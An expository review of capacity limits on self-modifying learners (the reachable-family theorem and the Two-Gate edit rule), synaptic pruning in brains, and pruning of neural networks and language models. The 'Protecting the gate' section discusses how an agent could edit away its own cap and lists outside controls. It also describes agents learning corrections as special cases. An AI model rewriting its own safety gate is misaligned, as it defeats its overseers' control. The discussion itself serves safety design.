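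Learning theory usually treats the family of rules a learner can choose from as fixed. For a learner that changes its family, Wang and colleagues define the reachable family, which contains every rule in every family the agent could arrive at under its policy for accepting changes. The reachable family can be much larger than any family the agent uses at one time. For example, suppose an agent holds only one rule at a time but can replace it with any other rule. Its family always has a VC dimension of zero, because a single rule can label a point in only one way, but its reachable family has an infinite VC dimension. Capping the VC dimension of each version of an agent therefore doesn't necessarily cap that of its reachable family.

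In their main theorem, Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying agent's reachable family is distribution-free learnable, or PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable, if and only if its VC dimension is finite. A family is learnable in this sense if, for any error tolerance ε and failure probability δ, some finite number of examples is enough to bring the learner's error within ε of the best rule in the family with probability at least 1 − δ, no matter what process generates the examples.

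Both halves of the proof apply classical results to this new object. If the VC dimension is at most K, then with high probability the error measured on m examples is within a constant times √((K + ln(1/δ))/m) of the true error for every rule in the family at once, including the one the learner picks. If the VC dimension is infinite, then however many examples the learner sees, there is a larger set of points that the family can label in every possible way. The labels it has seen then leave the others open, and a better training method can't fix this.

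### The Two-Gate rule

Wang and colleagues turn the theorem into a rule for accepting edits. Before the agent looks at its validation data (examples kept out of training), someone fixes a family with VC dimension at most K. The agent may adopt an edit only if the edited version stays inside that family and its measured error on the validation data falls by at least

2ε + τ, where ε = constant × √((K + ln(1/δ))/n).

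Here n is the number of validation examples, and τ is the smallest real improvement worth having. The factor of 2 is needed because chance could make the old version look worse than it is by up to ε and the new version look better by the same amount. Except with probability δ, a drop larger than 2ε can't be due to chance alone. Each accepted edit therefore lowers the true error by at least τ, which limits how many edits the agent can accept. If its error starts at 30%, the best rule in the family has an error of 10%, and τ is one percentage point, it can accept at most 20 edits.

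The theorem leaves the constant unspecified. Taking it as 1, with 10,000 validation examples and δ at 5%:

- For K = 10 (polynomials up to degree 9), ε is 0.036, so an edit must cut the measured error by 7.2 percentage points plus τ.
- For K = 1,000 (up to degree 999), ε is 0.317, so an edit must cut it by 63.3 points plus τ.

In the second case the gate effectively blocks every edit. Random guessing between "yes" and "no" already has an error of about 50%, so no edit could improve on it by 63 points. The agent would need about 770,000 validation examples to bring the margin back down to 7.2 points. The cap may rise as data accumulates, so the rule ties the agent's growth to evidence rather than fixing its size.

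The wide margin also lets the agent reuse the same validation examples for many edits. Normally, a developer who tests version after version on the same validation set will eventually find one that does well by luck. The Two-Gate rule guards against this because its bound covers every rule in the fixed family at once. The family, the cap and the margin must not depend on the validation results.

### How far the argument carries

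Wang and colleagues also prove a "destruction" result, in which an agent edits itself until its reachable family is no longer learnable. The proof assumes that the agent can always find an edit that raises its VC dimension by at least one without worsening its fit to the evidence, and that its utility, the score it tries to increase, includes a bonus for capacity. The agent then keeps accepting edits, and its capacity grows without bound. Together, the two assumptions come close to stating the conclusion, and few developers would reward an agent for its VC dimension.

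They reply that the theorem and the Two-Gate rule don't need the bonus, because any policy that allows capacity to increase can cross the boundary unless something caps it. That is right, but it shows only that runaway growth is possible. The destruction result also relies on an agent that accepts any gain, however small. The proof scales utility to lie between 0 and 1, so on fixed evidence an agent that demanded a gain of at least 0.01 from each edit would stop after at most 100 edits.

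Genetic programming is better evidence that learners grow without being rewarded for it, but the evidence is about program size. Programs evolved for the multiplexer grew to a million nodes, even though the problem has only six binary inputs. Those inputs allow 64 patterns, so no family of programs for the problem can have a VC dimension above 64. This bloat therefore supports the claim that selection on performance alone can make a system larger, but leaves open whether such selection also drives expressive capacity past what the data can support.

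Modern neural networks pose a more serious difficulty because they often generalise well with far more capacity than worst-case bounds seem to allow. If a model had a VC dimension of a billion, the margin in the Two-Gate rule would stay above 100 percentage points, and no edit could pass, until the developer had more than 4 billion validation examples. Yet developers improve such models all the time. Wang and colleagues accept that a fixed, very large model may generalise well because of its training method and the structure of real data. They claim only that a worst-case guarantee needs bounded capacity, and that an agent which keeps enlarging itself cannot rely on those favourable conditions in general. An agent that crosses the boundary therefore loses the guarantee but does not necessarily fail.

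The guarantee also assumes that all examples are drawn independently from one unchanging source. A deployed agent rarely has such data, because its earlier actions influence what it encounters next and its users' needs change. Wang and colleagues call their results a baseline for such cases and say a real guarantee would need other statistical tools, such as corrections for a shifting distribution. They add in an appendix that if validation results shape the edits an agent proposes, the agent needs fresh validation data or some other safeguard. That would apply to any coding agent that reads its failed validation tests before deciding what to change.

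An engineer would have to use an upper bound on the capacity of an agent with a language model, a planner and a folder of scripts, because nobody can determine such an agent's VC dimension directly. Wang and colleagues require the bound to cover the whole reachable family, including combinations of edits to different parts, and they call constructing such bounds an open problem.

A crude bound exists for an agent that runs on a fixed model with no randomness and can change only a 25-kilobyte file of instructions. The file has 200,000 bits, so the agent can reach at most about 2^200,000 different rules. Labelling k points in every possible way takes 2^k rules, so the VC dimension is at most about 200,000. A hard cap on file size therefore also caps capacity. But the bound, though valid, is far too loose to be practical, because with the constant again taken as 1, a margin of ten percentage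 points would require about 80 million validation examples.

### Protecting the gate

An agent that can edit the gate can remove the cap it enforces. Wang and colleagues acknowledge a regress, since whatever guards the gate needs guarding too. They propose permitting only edits to the gate that preserve the cap, but don't claim that this fully solves the problem. A follow-up paper, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026), lists practical protections, including monitors that the agent can't alter, approval by an outside system, limits built into hardware, and a sandbox (an isolated environment) for proposed edits. All of these place enforcement outside the part of the system that the agent can rewrite, as Anthropic's cap on hosted memory stores does.

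The follow-up also gives a safety reason for limiting capacity. People can supply only a limited number of corrections, and an agent whose capacity is large compared with that number may learn each correction as a special case and leave its general behaviour unchanged. It would then pass a test on the corrected examples but repeat the mistake elsewhere.

Wang and colleagues ran a small experiment that varied how long a classifier trained but kept the family of models the same, so it doesn't directly test a capacity cap. They trained the classifier on artificial data and limited how far training could move it by capping the sum of the step sizes at 2.40. Without the cap, the sum reached 5.76. Accuracy was almost the same, at 91.7% with the cap and 91.5% without. The gap between test loss and training loss was 0.030 with the cap and 0.058 without, but the reported spreads were 0.034 and 0.037,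 so the two ranges overlap heavily. When both classifiers then received the same corrections, the capped one improved by 0.0050 and the uncapped one by 0.0044, again with spreads much larger than the difference.

### Too little memory

A limit can also be too tight. Wang and colleagues prove in their original paper that restricting an agent's persistent memory to a fixed size can make an easy problem unlearnable. The problem is to find a threshold k among the whole numbers, where numbers from k upwards are labelled "yes" and smaller numbers "no". The family of such thresholds has a VC dimension of 1, and an ordinary computer can learn it by remembering the smallest number labelled "yes" so far.

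If the learner has one byte of memory, it has only 256 possible internal states. There are infinitely many possible thresholds, so some training sets with different correct thresholds must leave it in the same state. It then gives the same answers in both cases, and in at least one of them it keeps making errors that more data won't fix. The same is true for any other fixed number of states.

The proof depends on the numbers having no upper limit. If every number were below a million, about 20 bits would be enough to store the threshold. The continual-learning bound in the previous section gave how much memory some sequences of tasks require. This result shows that no fixed amount is enough for every version of even a very simple problem. A designer who wants an agent to keep learning reliably therefore has to limit the range of rules the agent can reach and still leave it enough memory to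 find the right one.

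## How the brain removes synapses

The mammalian brain builds far more synapses than it will keep, then removes many of them over several years, whereas penalties and gates check growth before it happens. Synapses are the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another, and they are the biological counterpart of weights in an artificial network. Synaptic pruning has inspired algorithms for shrinking artificial networks, and it looks like a precedent for limiting growth in general. How good a precedent it is depends on how many synapses the brain removes, how it selects them and what it gains by losing them.

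### Counting synapses in human brains

Most of the human figures come from the neurologist Peter Huttenlocher, who counted synapses in post-mortem tissue under an electron microscope. In 1979 he published counts from one layer of the frontal cortex in 21 people, from newborns to a 90-year-old. Synapse density peaked at age one to two, at about 50% above the adult average, then fell until about age 16. In 1982 he and his colleagues reported that the primary visual cortex loses about 40% of its synapses between 8 months and 11 years.

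The timing varies by region. In 1997 Huttenlocher and Arun Dabholkar found that synapse density in the auditory cortex peaks at about 3 months and stops falling by the age of 12. In the prefrontal cortex, which supports planning and self-control, it peaks after 15 months and falls until mid-adolescence.

In 2011, Zdravko Petanjek and colleagues counted spines, the tiny protrusions that hold most excitatory synapses on a neuron's dendrites (the branches where it receives signals). Spines are visible under an ordinary light microscope. The team found that children had two to three times as many spines per length of dendrite in the prefrontal cortex as adults. According to *Postnatal development of layer III pyramidal cells*, which compares these human data with data from marmosets, spine density on one set of dendrites peaked at 3 years and kept falling into the third decade of life.

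In monkeys, the loss differs greatly between brain regions. *Pyramidal cell development* reports that peak spine density at three and a half months was roughly 30 spines per 10 micrometres of dendrite across regions. It then fell to about 6 in the primary visual cortex but only to about 25 in the prefrontal cortex.

The last column of this table converts each result into the share of the peak that disappears.

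| Tissue | Unit | Peak compared with adult level | Fall from peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human frontal cortex (Huttenlocher, 1979) | Synapses per volume | 1.5 times | 33% |
| Human visual cortex (Huttenlocher and colleagues, 1982) | Synapses | About 1.7 times | 40% |
| Human prefrontal cortex (Petanjek and colleagues, 2011) | Spines per length | 2 to 3 times | 50% to 67% |
| Monkey visual cortex | Spines per length | 5 times | 80% |
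| Monkey prefrontal cortex | Spines per length | 1.2 times | 17% |

Reviews usually summarize these findings as a single percentage of synapses lost. *Balancing Microglial Density and Activation in Central Nervous System Development and Disease* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gives about 40% for cortical synapses, *Maturational Changes in Prefrontal and Amygdala Circuits in Adolescence* gives about half for the prefrontal cortex, and *Network Design and the Brain* (Navlakha, Bar-Joseph and Barth, 2018) gives 50–60%. Each figure is close to some primary count, but the counts differ in region, age and unit. It is also easy to mistake a peak 50% above the adult level for a loss of one half, when it means a loss of one third.

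Synapse density can also mislead. *Postnatal development of layer III pyramidal cells* points out that a count per volume depends on everything else in the tissue. If the cortex expanded by 25% as its supporting cells and fibres grew, synapse density would fall by 20% even if no synapses were lost. Counting spines along a dendrite avoids this problem, but a dendrite that grows longer can gain spines in total while its spine density falls.

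The counts also differ on when the loss happens. *Rethinking schizophrenia in the context of normal neurodevelopment* describes a study by Bob Jacobs and colleagues in which spine numbers halved between the mid-twenties and age 40, then stayed level up to age 106. The same review describes Petanjek's data as roughly stable from age 5 to 20, whereas Huttenlocher's frontal counts fell over most of that period. Every human study compares different people who died at different ages, so a few unusual brains can shift the curve. There is good evidence that the cortex loses a large share of its synapses after early childhood, but it does not support a single percentage for the whole brain.

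### From a weak synapse to a missing one

Much of what biologists know about synapse removal comes from studies of the visual system in mice. Nerve fibres from both eyes run to a relay station called the lateral geniculate nucleus. Four days after birth the two sets of fibres overlap there, and by day ten each set occupies its own area.

Synapse removal begins with competition between inputs. A synapse strengthens when its input repeatedly fires together with the receiving neuron, and weakens when the input fires out of step with it. Nearby fibres from the same eye tend to fire together, so they reinforce one another, and the eye with more fibres in a given spot gradually takes it over.

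In the standard account, which Wang, Pan and colleagues summarise, the weakened synapse is then labelled by complement, a set of proteins that the immune system also uses to mark bacteria. One of these proteins, C1q, attaches to inactive synapses and triggers a reaction that coats them with another, C3b. Microglia, the brain's resident immune cells, have a receptor for C3b called CR3. They bind to the coated synapse, engulf it and digest it. Astrocytes, another type of supporting cell, can also take in synaptic material, using the receptors MEGF10 and MERTK.

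*Microglia regulate synaptic development and plasticity* describes the two studies that established the role of microglia. In 2011 Rosa Paolicelli and colleagues found synaptic proteins inside the microglia of 15-day-old mice. Mice without CX3CR1, a receptor through which neurons signal to microglia, had more spines than normal at that age. Dorothy Schafer and colleagues then measured how much material microglia in the relay station engulf from the eyes' fibres. Wang, Pan and colleagues report that mice without CR3 keep about 60% more synapses there than normal mice.

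More recent work suggests that the receiving neuron helps to mark a synapse for removal. Caspase-3, an enzyme best known for dismantling dying cells, can also act locally without killing the neuron. *Activity-dependent synapse elimination requires caspase-3 activation* reports that silencing the input from one eye raised caspase-3 activity in the relay station of mice, but silencing both eyes' input did not. Silence alone is therefore not enough to trigger it, and the synapse apparently has to be weaker than its active neighbours.

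The same researchers tested whether caspase-3 is necessary. They stimulated the fibres from the eyes twice in quick succession and compared the two responses. In normal mice the second response is smaller, because the first pulse uses up much of the available transmitter (the chemical that carries the signal). In mice without caspase-3 the second response was larger relative to the first, which suggests that they had kept surplus sites for releasing transmitter. The researchers also report that microglia in these mice were worse at eliminating synapses.

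### Mice without microglia

If microglia do most of the pruning, an animal without microglia should end up with too many synapses. Until recently, researchers could not test this without also affecting other cells. They either disabled a single gene throughout the body or gave mice a drug that kills microglia but also affects immune cells in the blood. A newer line of mice lacks a short stretch of DNA that controls the *Csf1r* gene, which microglia need to survive. These mice never develop microglia, yet they look healthy. *Deletion of a Csf1r enhancer selectively impacts CSF1R expression* found no sign of abnormal sight or hearing in them.

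Two groups have now counted synapses in this line. *Lifelong absence of microglia alters hippocampal glutamatergic networks* (Surala, Soso-Zdravkovic and colleagues, 2024) found normal numbers of synapses in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, at 9 to 10 days and in young adults. *Typical development of synaptic and neuronal properties can proceed without microglia* (O'Keeffe, Booker and colleagues, 2025) found normal spine density in the hippocampus at 14 and 28 days, including at the age where Paolicelli's group had found an excess. The fibres from the two eyes separated on schedule, even though the brains contained less than 5% of the usual genetic messages for making C1q. Sensitivity to a seizure-inducing drug and the coordination of activity between distant regions were also normal.

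The two groups agree on the number of synapses but not on how well the synapses work. Surala and colleagues found that hippocampal neurons needed more current to fire and received much weaker signals from a neighbouring area, although the mice recognised new objects as well as their littermates did. O'Keeffe and colleagues dispute the finding about current. Surala's team had raised the current in steps of 25 picoamperes, which is very coarse when the threshold is only about 50. O'Keeffe's team raised the current smoothly and saw no difference. They called for further work to reconcile the results.

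Removing one gene from microglia could do more harm than removing the microglia altogether for several reasons. O'Keeffe and colleagues suggest that microglia without a key receptor may malfunction, so the excess synapses could result from damage by faulty cells rather than the loss of a normal function. The missing genes may also matter elsewhere in the body, since complement and CX3CR1 affect blood vessels and energy supply. Or other cells may take over when microglia are absent from the start, but not when faulty microglia block them.

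Astrocytes are the obvious substitutes, and the evidence on them conflicts. Surala and colleagues found reactive astrocytes (cells in a state associated with injury) containing synaptic markers in their young adult mice. O'Keeffe and colleagues found no more synaptic material in astrocytes than usual at 14 days. But they compared five normal mice with four mutants, using a stain that doesn't fill the whole astrocyte, so they could have missed a moderate increase. Neurons may also be able to withdraw synapses without help.

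The effect of losing microglia also depends on the region. *Microglia regulate nucleus accumbens synaptic development and circuit function* used the same mouse line and found that too few excitatory synapses formed in the nucleus accumbens, an area involved in motivation, during the second and third weeks of life. Most of the electrical differences had disappeared by adulthood, but the animals' avoidance of threats was still abnormal. Killing microglia in that area for a short time in the second week disrupted synapse formation and adult behaviour in a similar way. In this region microglia seem to help build synapses, which is hard to reconcile with the view that they mainly remove them.

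The older view remains common. *Microglia and immune signaling as architects of the brain* (Kim, Solek and Ruthazer, 2026) still lists synaptic pruning among the demonstrated roles of the signal that acts through CX3CR1. The claim that microglia are necessary no longer holds for normal synapse numbers in the hippocampus or for the separation of the two eyes' fibres. Microglia may still remove synapses in an ordinary brain, because a normal final count doesn't show which cells removed them. The caspase-3 results fit the idea that differences in activity determine which synapses are removed, and that more than one type of cell can remove them.

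### Weakening during sleep

Giulio Tononi and Chiara Cirelli proposed in 2003 that the brain also weakens its synapses broadly during sleep each night, while the strongest synapses stay stronger than the rest. According to their synaptic homeostasis hypothesis, this offsets the effect of learning while awake, which strengthens synapses overall. That strengthening uses energy and, as in the bounded networks described earlier, leaves less room for further strengthening.

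The best-known measurement supporting it came in 2017, when Luisa de Vivo, Tononi, Cirelli and others reconstructed 6,920 synapses from the motor and sensory cortex of mice. The area of contact between the two neurons was about 18% smaller after sleep than after waking, but the largest synapses, roughly a fifth of the total, did not shrink. Graham Diering and colleagues reported in the same year that synapses in the mouse forebrain lose some of their receptors during sleep.

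Critics such as the neuroscientist Marcos Frank have argued that the hypothesis treats sleep as one uniform process and neglects evidence that sleep can strengthen synapses. In 2014 Guang Yang and colleagues trained mice to run on a rotating rod and found that sleep afterwards increased the number of new spines on particular branches of neurons in the motor cortex. In 2021 Brian Cary and Gina Turrigiano measured synaptic strength in the visual cortex of young rats and found no general change between periods spent mostly asleep and periods spent mostly awake.

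A 2024 study of zebrafish larvae by Anya Suppermpool and colleagues may explain part of the disagreement. They repeatedly imaged all the excitatory synapses on single neurons. The number of synapses rose during waking and fell during sleep, but only in some types of neuron. The loss was greatest after the fish had been awake for a long time and smallest in the second half of an undisturbed night. Researchers who average over cell types, or sample late in the night, could easily find no change.

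The mouse results concern the size and strength of synapses more than their number, so they describe a different process from the loss of a third or more of the cortex's synapses during childhood. If the hypothesis is right, nightly weakening keeps total synaptic strength within a working range, so learning can continue the next day.

### Choosing connections after learning

Building synapses and then destroying them looks wasteful, and theorists have used models to try to explain why the brain does it. In the late 1990s, Gal Chechik, Isaac Meilijson and Eytan Ruppin studied which connections memory networks related to Hopfield's should keep if they can have only a limited number.

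Suppose a network can maintain only 500 connections. It could grow 500 at random and store its memories in those, or it could grow 1,000, store the memories and then keep the 500 most useful. In the model, a connection's strength reflects how much it contributes to recall, so the network does best by deleting the weak ones. In *Neuronal Regulation Implements Efficient Synaptic Pruning*, Chechik, Meilijson and Ruppin calculated that this rule is optimal when the network deletes more than half of its connections, and close to optimal when it deletes fewer.

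Pruning is an advantage only when the network's synaptic resources are limited. When Chechik and colleagues removed every constraint on the synapses, the network performed best when all of them were left as learning had set them. Pruning reduced the resources needed to run the network, and choosing carefully which synapses to remove kept the loss in performance small.

Their paper also describes how neurons could find the weak synapses without any central record. At each step every synapse decays a little:

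new strength = W − W^α × η,

where W is the present strength, η is a small random amount that is positive on average, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the decay depends on strength. The neuron then multiplies all its incoming synapses by one common factor, which brings its total input back to the original level. Experimenters had recently observed real neurons adjusting their synapses in this way.

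Suppose a neuron has two equally active synapses, of strength 10 and 1, and α is 0, so that each loses the same amount, say 0.5. They drop to 9.5 and 0.5. The neuron then multiplies both by 1.1 to restore the original total of 11, which gives 10.45 and 0.55. After another round they are at about 10.95 and 0.06, and in the third round the weak synapse disappears. The neuron has removed the weaker synapse and passed its share of the input to the stronger one without ever comparing the two. If α were 1, each would lose the same percentage, the rescaling would restore both, and random noise would slowly erase the difference between them.

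A ceiling on the strength of each synapse controls how many survive. If the ceiling is high, a few very strong synapses can supply all the input a neuron needs, and too many others disappear. A low ceiling preserves most synapses but restricts them to a narrow range of values, so each carries less information. Memory was best with a ceiling that led to the deletion of 40% to 60% of synapses, close to several of the human estimates. In a simulated network of 800 neurons holding 200 memories, recall stayed good after this much deletion. With random deletion, recall collapsed after a loss of about 20%.

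These networks learned all their patterns before pruning began, whereas a child keeps learning during pruning. The model therefore explains how a brain could preserve what it already knows with fewer synapses, but not how pruning affects new learning.

### Fast at first, then slower

In 2015, Saket Navlakha, Alison Barth and Ziv Bar-Joseph treated the same puzzle as a network design problem. Engineers who plan roads or computer networks usually begin with a few links and add more where traffic is heavy, which they can do because they see all the traffic. No part of the brain has such an overview, so the simplest way to find out whether a connection is useful is to build it and see how much traffic it carries.

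Their algorithm sends signals through a network that starts with a great many random connections. It counts how often each connection is used and periodically removes the least-used ones. The researchers varied only the pruning schedule, so every network started and finished with the same number of connections. They scored the final networks on efficiency (how directly a signal gets from source to target) and robustness (how well signals still get through when parts of the route fail).

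To find out which pruning schedule the brain follows, Navlakha and colleagues stained synapses in the part of the mouse cortex that processes touch from the whiskers and used machine learning to identify them in electron microscope images. They counted more than 20,000 synapses from 41 animals at 16 time points. The number fell quickly at first and then more slowly. In the simulations, networks pruned on this kind of schedule were 20–30% more efficient and robust than networks pruned at a constant or rising rate.

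Early signals are enough to expose many useless connections. The paper compares this to an airline, which will soon discover that Los Angeles to New York is a busy route and that Des Moines to Fort Lauderdale is not. Removing these connections early leaves more time to judge the close cases and reduces upkeep. For example, if a network goes from 1,000 connections to 500 in four rounds by removing 125 each time, it maintains 875, 750, 625 and 500. If it instead removes 250, 125, 75 and 50, it maintains 750, 625, 550 and 500, which is about 12% fewer in total.

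The tissue counts are better evidence for the pruning schedule than for its explanation. Each animal was measured only once, so the curve shows the net change in synapses. A slower fall could mean that fewer synapses were removed or that more new ones grew. The simulated benefit was in routing signals, and Navlakha and colleagues did not measure whether mice with a different pruning schedule learn or behave any worse.

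Millán, Torres and colleagues (2021), in *Growth strategy determines the memory and structural properties of brain networks*, asked why a brain doesn't start at its adult density of synapses. Their model combines a Hopfield-type memory with a network that gains and loses connections over time. The chance that a neuron gains or loses a connection depends partly on the current it receives, so activity and wiring shape each other. The model can settle into either of two states. In one, a few neurons become heavily connected hubs and the network recalls its stored pattern despite random noise in the neurons. In the other, connections remain evenly spread and the noise prevents recall.

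A temporary excess of connections can make a network more likely to recall a memory. In one set of runs, Millán and colleagues started 1,600 neurons with an average of 40 connections each and let the average fall to 20. Even with identical settings, some runs kept the memory and others lost it, depending on whether hubs survived the decline. The researchers found that a noisy network can recover its memory later only if it has gone through the dense period, and that intermediate densities achieve this with the least energy. The network stores only one pattern, however, so the result is about how stable a memory is and provides little evidence of how many a brain can hold.

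All of these models require the network to end with fewer connections than it could use, and they address how best to get there. None shows that a smaller network is more capable than a larger one that needs no more resources to run.

### Energy, space and ability

Children become better at language, reasoning and planning during the same years in which their cortex loses synapses, so the number of connections is a poor guide to what a brain can do. The loss doesn't necessarily cause the improvement, because the surviving synapses are also changing, long nerve fibres are gaining insulation that speeds up their signals, and the child is accumulating experience. In the monkey data, the prefrontal cortex loses a much smaller share of its spine density than the visual cortex, which also counts against a simple rule that more pruning means more ability. Navlakha and colleagues mention disorders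 at both extremes, with too many synapses in Fragile X syndrome and too few in Rett syndrome.

Growth continues after pruning slows down. In adult animals, learning and new experiences produce new spines. Most of these disappear, quickly at first and then more slowly, much as in development, but some remain. Arctic ground squirrels lose synapses when they hibernate, overproduce them on waking and return to their earlier level within about two hours. The number of synapses in an adult thus reflects a balance between formation and removal, which can shift when conditions change. This resembles replacement within a fixed limit more than a ban on new connections.

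The energy supply is a plausible source of that budget, because signalling across synapses uses a lot of energy. Christopher Kuzawa and colleagues estimated in 2014 that the human brain's demand for glucose peaks at about the age of five, when it equals roughly two thirds of the energy the body uses at rest. An adult brain takes about a fifth. A body could hardly keep giving the brain a child's share of its energy while also growing to adult size. The skull also limits the volume of brain tissue, but a shortage of space is unlikely to drive prefrontal pruning. The brain reaches about nine tenths of its adult size by the age of six, and the pruning continues for many years after that.

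Energy and tissue physically limit a brain whether or not it prunes. Pruning makes good use of a limited supply of both, and the models show why choosing connections after some experience works better than fixing them in advance. Pruning is weak evidence for a ceiling on capability, because adults keep learning languages, trades and whole fields of knowledge for decades after their synapse numbers have levelled off.

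## Pruning artificial networks

To prune an artificial network, an engineer sets some of its weights to zero and keeps them there. A network at 70% sparsity has lost 70% of its weights. Engineers have an advantage over a growing brain because they can test the whole network and use the result to decide which weights it doesn't need.

### Scoring a weight

The simplest rule deletes the weights closest to zero. This magnitude rule is quick and often good enough, since a tiny weight usually passes on a tiny signal. It fails when the network's error is very sensitive to a small weight.

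Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, proposed a better score in the late 1980s. A weight's saliency is the rise in training error that deleting it would cause. Deleting every weight in turn and measuring the error each time would take far too long, so they estimated the rise from the shape of the error around the trained network. If one weight changes by a small amount d,

change in error ≈ g × d + ½ × h × d²,

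where g is the slope of the error at the current weight and h is the curvature, or how fast the slope itself changes. Training ends near a minimum, where the slope is zero, so the first term drops out. Deleting a weight w changes it by −w, which gives

saliency = ½ × h × w².

A weight of 0.5 with a curvature of 0.01 has a saliency of 0.00125, and a weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 1 has a saliency of 0.005. Pruning by magnitude removes the 0.1 weight, while pruning by saliency removes the 0.5 weight. Removing the 0.1 weight increases the error four times as much.

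The formula assumes that deletions do not interact, so that the damage from removing two weights equals the sum of the damage from removing each one alone. This is often false, but calculating all the interactions was impractical at the time. Le Cun and his co-authors worked on a network that read handwritten digits and had 2,578 parameters, so a table of the curvatures for every pair of parameters would have had about 6.5 million entries.

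On that network, the predicted error matched the measured error for the first 800 or so deletions, about 30% of the parameters. After that, the measured error was higher than predicted. Retraining the surviving weights kept the error on both old and new digits almost unchanged until about 60% of the parameters had been deleted. Le Cun and colleagues therefore recommend repeatedly training, scoring and deleting. They also note that deleting small weights and retraining in ever smaller steps turns into weight decay, which shrinks weights steadily during training, so pruning then differs little from the penalties described earlier.

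### Repairing the weights that remain

Weights interact when their inputs are correlated. Suppose two inputs to a neuron are always equal, and their weights are 0.5 and 0.1. Deleting the 0.1 weight and raising the other to 0.6 leaves the neuron's output unchanged. *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, from the early 1990s, introduced Optimal Brain Surgeon, a method that calculates the best adjustment of this kind whenever it deletes a weight. The method requires inverting the full matrix of the error's second derivatives, which is impossible to do directly for a large network.

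Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, made the idea work for language models by treating each layer as a separate problem. Their method runs some sample text through the model and records the inputs X that reach a layer. It then looks for pruned weights W′ that keep the layer's output close to what the original weights W produced, by minimising

‖WX − W′X‖²,

the sum of the squared differences. The weights form a grid, with one row for each neuron in the layer and one column for each input. The algorithm goes through the columns from left to right. In each row it deletes the weights whose loss would do least damage and adjusts the weights further to the right to compensate. It never returns to a column it has passed. Because of this restriction, all the neurons in a layer can share one sequence of matrix calculations, and the method can prune a model of 175 billion parameters in under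 four and a half hours on a single graphics processor.

A simpler method, called Wanda, makes no repairs at all. It comes from Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, and scores each weight as

score = |w| × ‖x‖,

where ‖x‖ is the typical size of the input that the weight multiplies (strictly, the square root of the sum of its squared values over the sample text). In large language models a few inputs are about 100 times bigger than the rest, so a weight of 0.01 on one of those matters as much as a weight of 1 on an ordinary input. The magnitude rule would delete it.

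Wanda is closely related to Optimal Brain Damage. If the error is the change in one neuron's output, the curvature for each weight is proportional to ‖x‖², so Wanda's score ranks the weights in the same order as saliency does. Wanda compares each weight only with others leading to the same neuron, and removes the same share of weights from every neuron. Sun and colleagues found that in language models this worked better than comparing weights across a whole layer, but they saw no such benefit in image classifiers.

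### Training a small network from the start

Although a trained network may need only a tenth of its weights, earlier attempts to train sparse networks from the start had led to slow learning and lower accuracy. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) suggested that the starting values were the problem. They hypothesized that a large network with random weights contains a much smaller one that, trained alone from its original starting values, matches the accuracy of the whole network in no more training steps. They called such a subnetwork a winning ticket.

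Frankle and Carbin looked for "winning tickets", small parts of a network that can match the whole network when trained alone. They trained the full network, deleted the smallest 20% of the weights in each layer (half that rate at the output), reset the rest to their initial random values, and repeated the process. Their main example was a digit-reading network with 266,000 weights. With 21% of the weights left, it reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the original, and with 13.5% left it was about 0.3 percentage points more accurate. A ticket with 3.6% of the weights, fewer than 10,000, still matched the original.

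The starting values were essential. When Frankle and Carbin kept the same pattern of connections but drew new random starting values, accuracy fell below the original network's once only 21% of the weights remained. With the original starting values, it did not fall below that level until only 2.9% remained.

Finding a ticket takes a lot of computation. If each round removes 20% of the remaining weights, getting down to 3.6% of the original number takes about 15 rounds, each with its own training run. The original hypothesis also did not hold reliably in larger networks. *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) revised it for deeper networks, where the surviving weights have to be reset to their values from early in training instead of their starting values. The survey *Dimensionality Reduced Training by Pruning and Freezing* (2022) reports that when engineers remove whole units,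 resetting the remaining weights to old values seems to work no better than drawing new ones.

A network may therefore need many more parameters to learn a skill than to perform it. If so, capping parameters during training would restrict capability more than applying the same cap to the finished model.

### How far language models can shrink

In 2023, Frantar and Alistarh removed 60% of the weights of OPT-175B, a large open model, with a negligible rise in perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and is roughly the number of equally likely next words that would leave it just as uncertain. With the magnitude rule, the same model kept its accuracy only when no more than 10% of its weights were removed, and it collapsed beyond 30%.

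Sun and colleagues compared the methods on LLaMA models at 50% sparsity, without retraining. The table shows average percentage accuracy on seven tests of language understanding and common sense.

| Method | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 30 billion | 65 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 60.0 | 62.6 | 65.4 | 67.0 |
| Magnitude | 46.9 | 47.6 | 53.8 | 62.7 |
| SparseGPT | 54.9 | 58.6 | 63.1 | 66.3 |
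| Wanda | 54.2 | 59.3 | 63.6 | 66.7 |

Larger models lose less accuracy at the same sparsity. At 65 billion parameters, removing half the weights seems to barely reduce accuracy. However, zeros scattered across a network save little time unless the hardware can skip them. Some Nvidia chips can do this if at least two of every four consecutive weights are zero, but imposing that pattern on the smallest model lowers its average accuracy after pruning with Wanda from 54.2% to 48.5%.

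Work published in 2026 is less encouraging, partly because it uses harder tests. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) pruned Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter model, and gave it school-level maths problems to solve in writing. Its score fell from 87.6% to 28.1% at 70% sparsity and to almost zero beyond that. Its recall of facts declined more gradually. At 70% the model still wrote well-formed arithmetic but, in the paper's example, left out a step. At 95% it only repeated parts of the question.

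Small errors add up in a long calculation, which may be why reasoning suffers first. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time solves about 85% of eight-step problems. If pruning lowers the success rate per step to 85%, the model solves only about 27%. The same decline would lower scores much less on a multiple-choice test or on questions about a single fact.

Pruning can also leave reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, unable to stop. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) tracked how the correct answers of an unpruned model from the Distill-Qwen family changed at 50% sparsity. On problems from the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, 56% stayed correct, 20% became wrong, and for the other 24% the model never finished reasoning. On a programming benchmark, only 38% stayed correct, and for another 38% the model never finished. The paper attributes part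 of the problem to repetitive loops. At 70% sparsity, related models were roughly three to six times as likely as their unpruned versions to go from useful reasoning into repetition.

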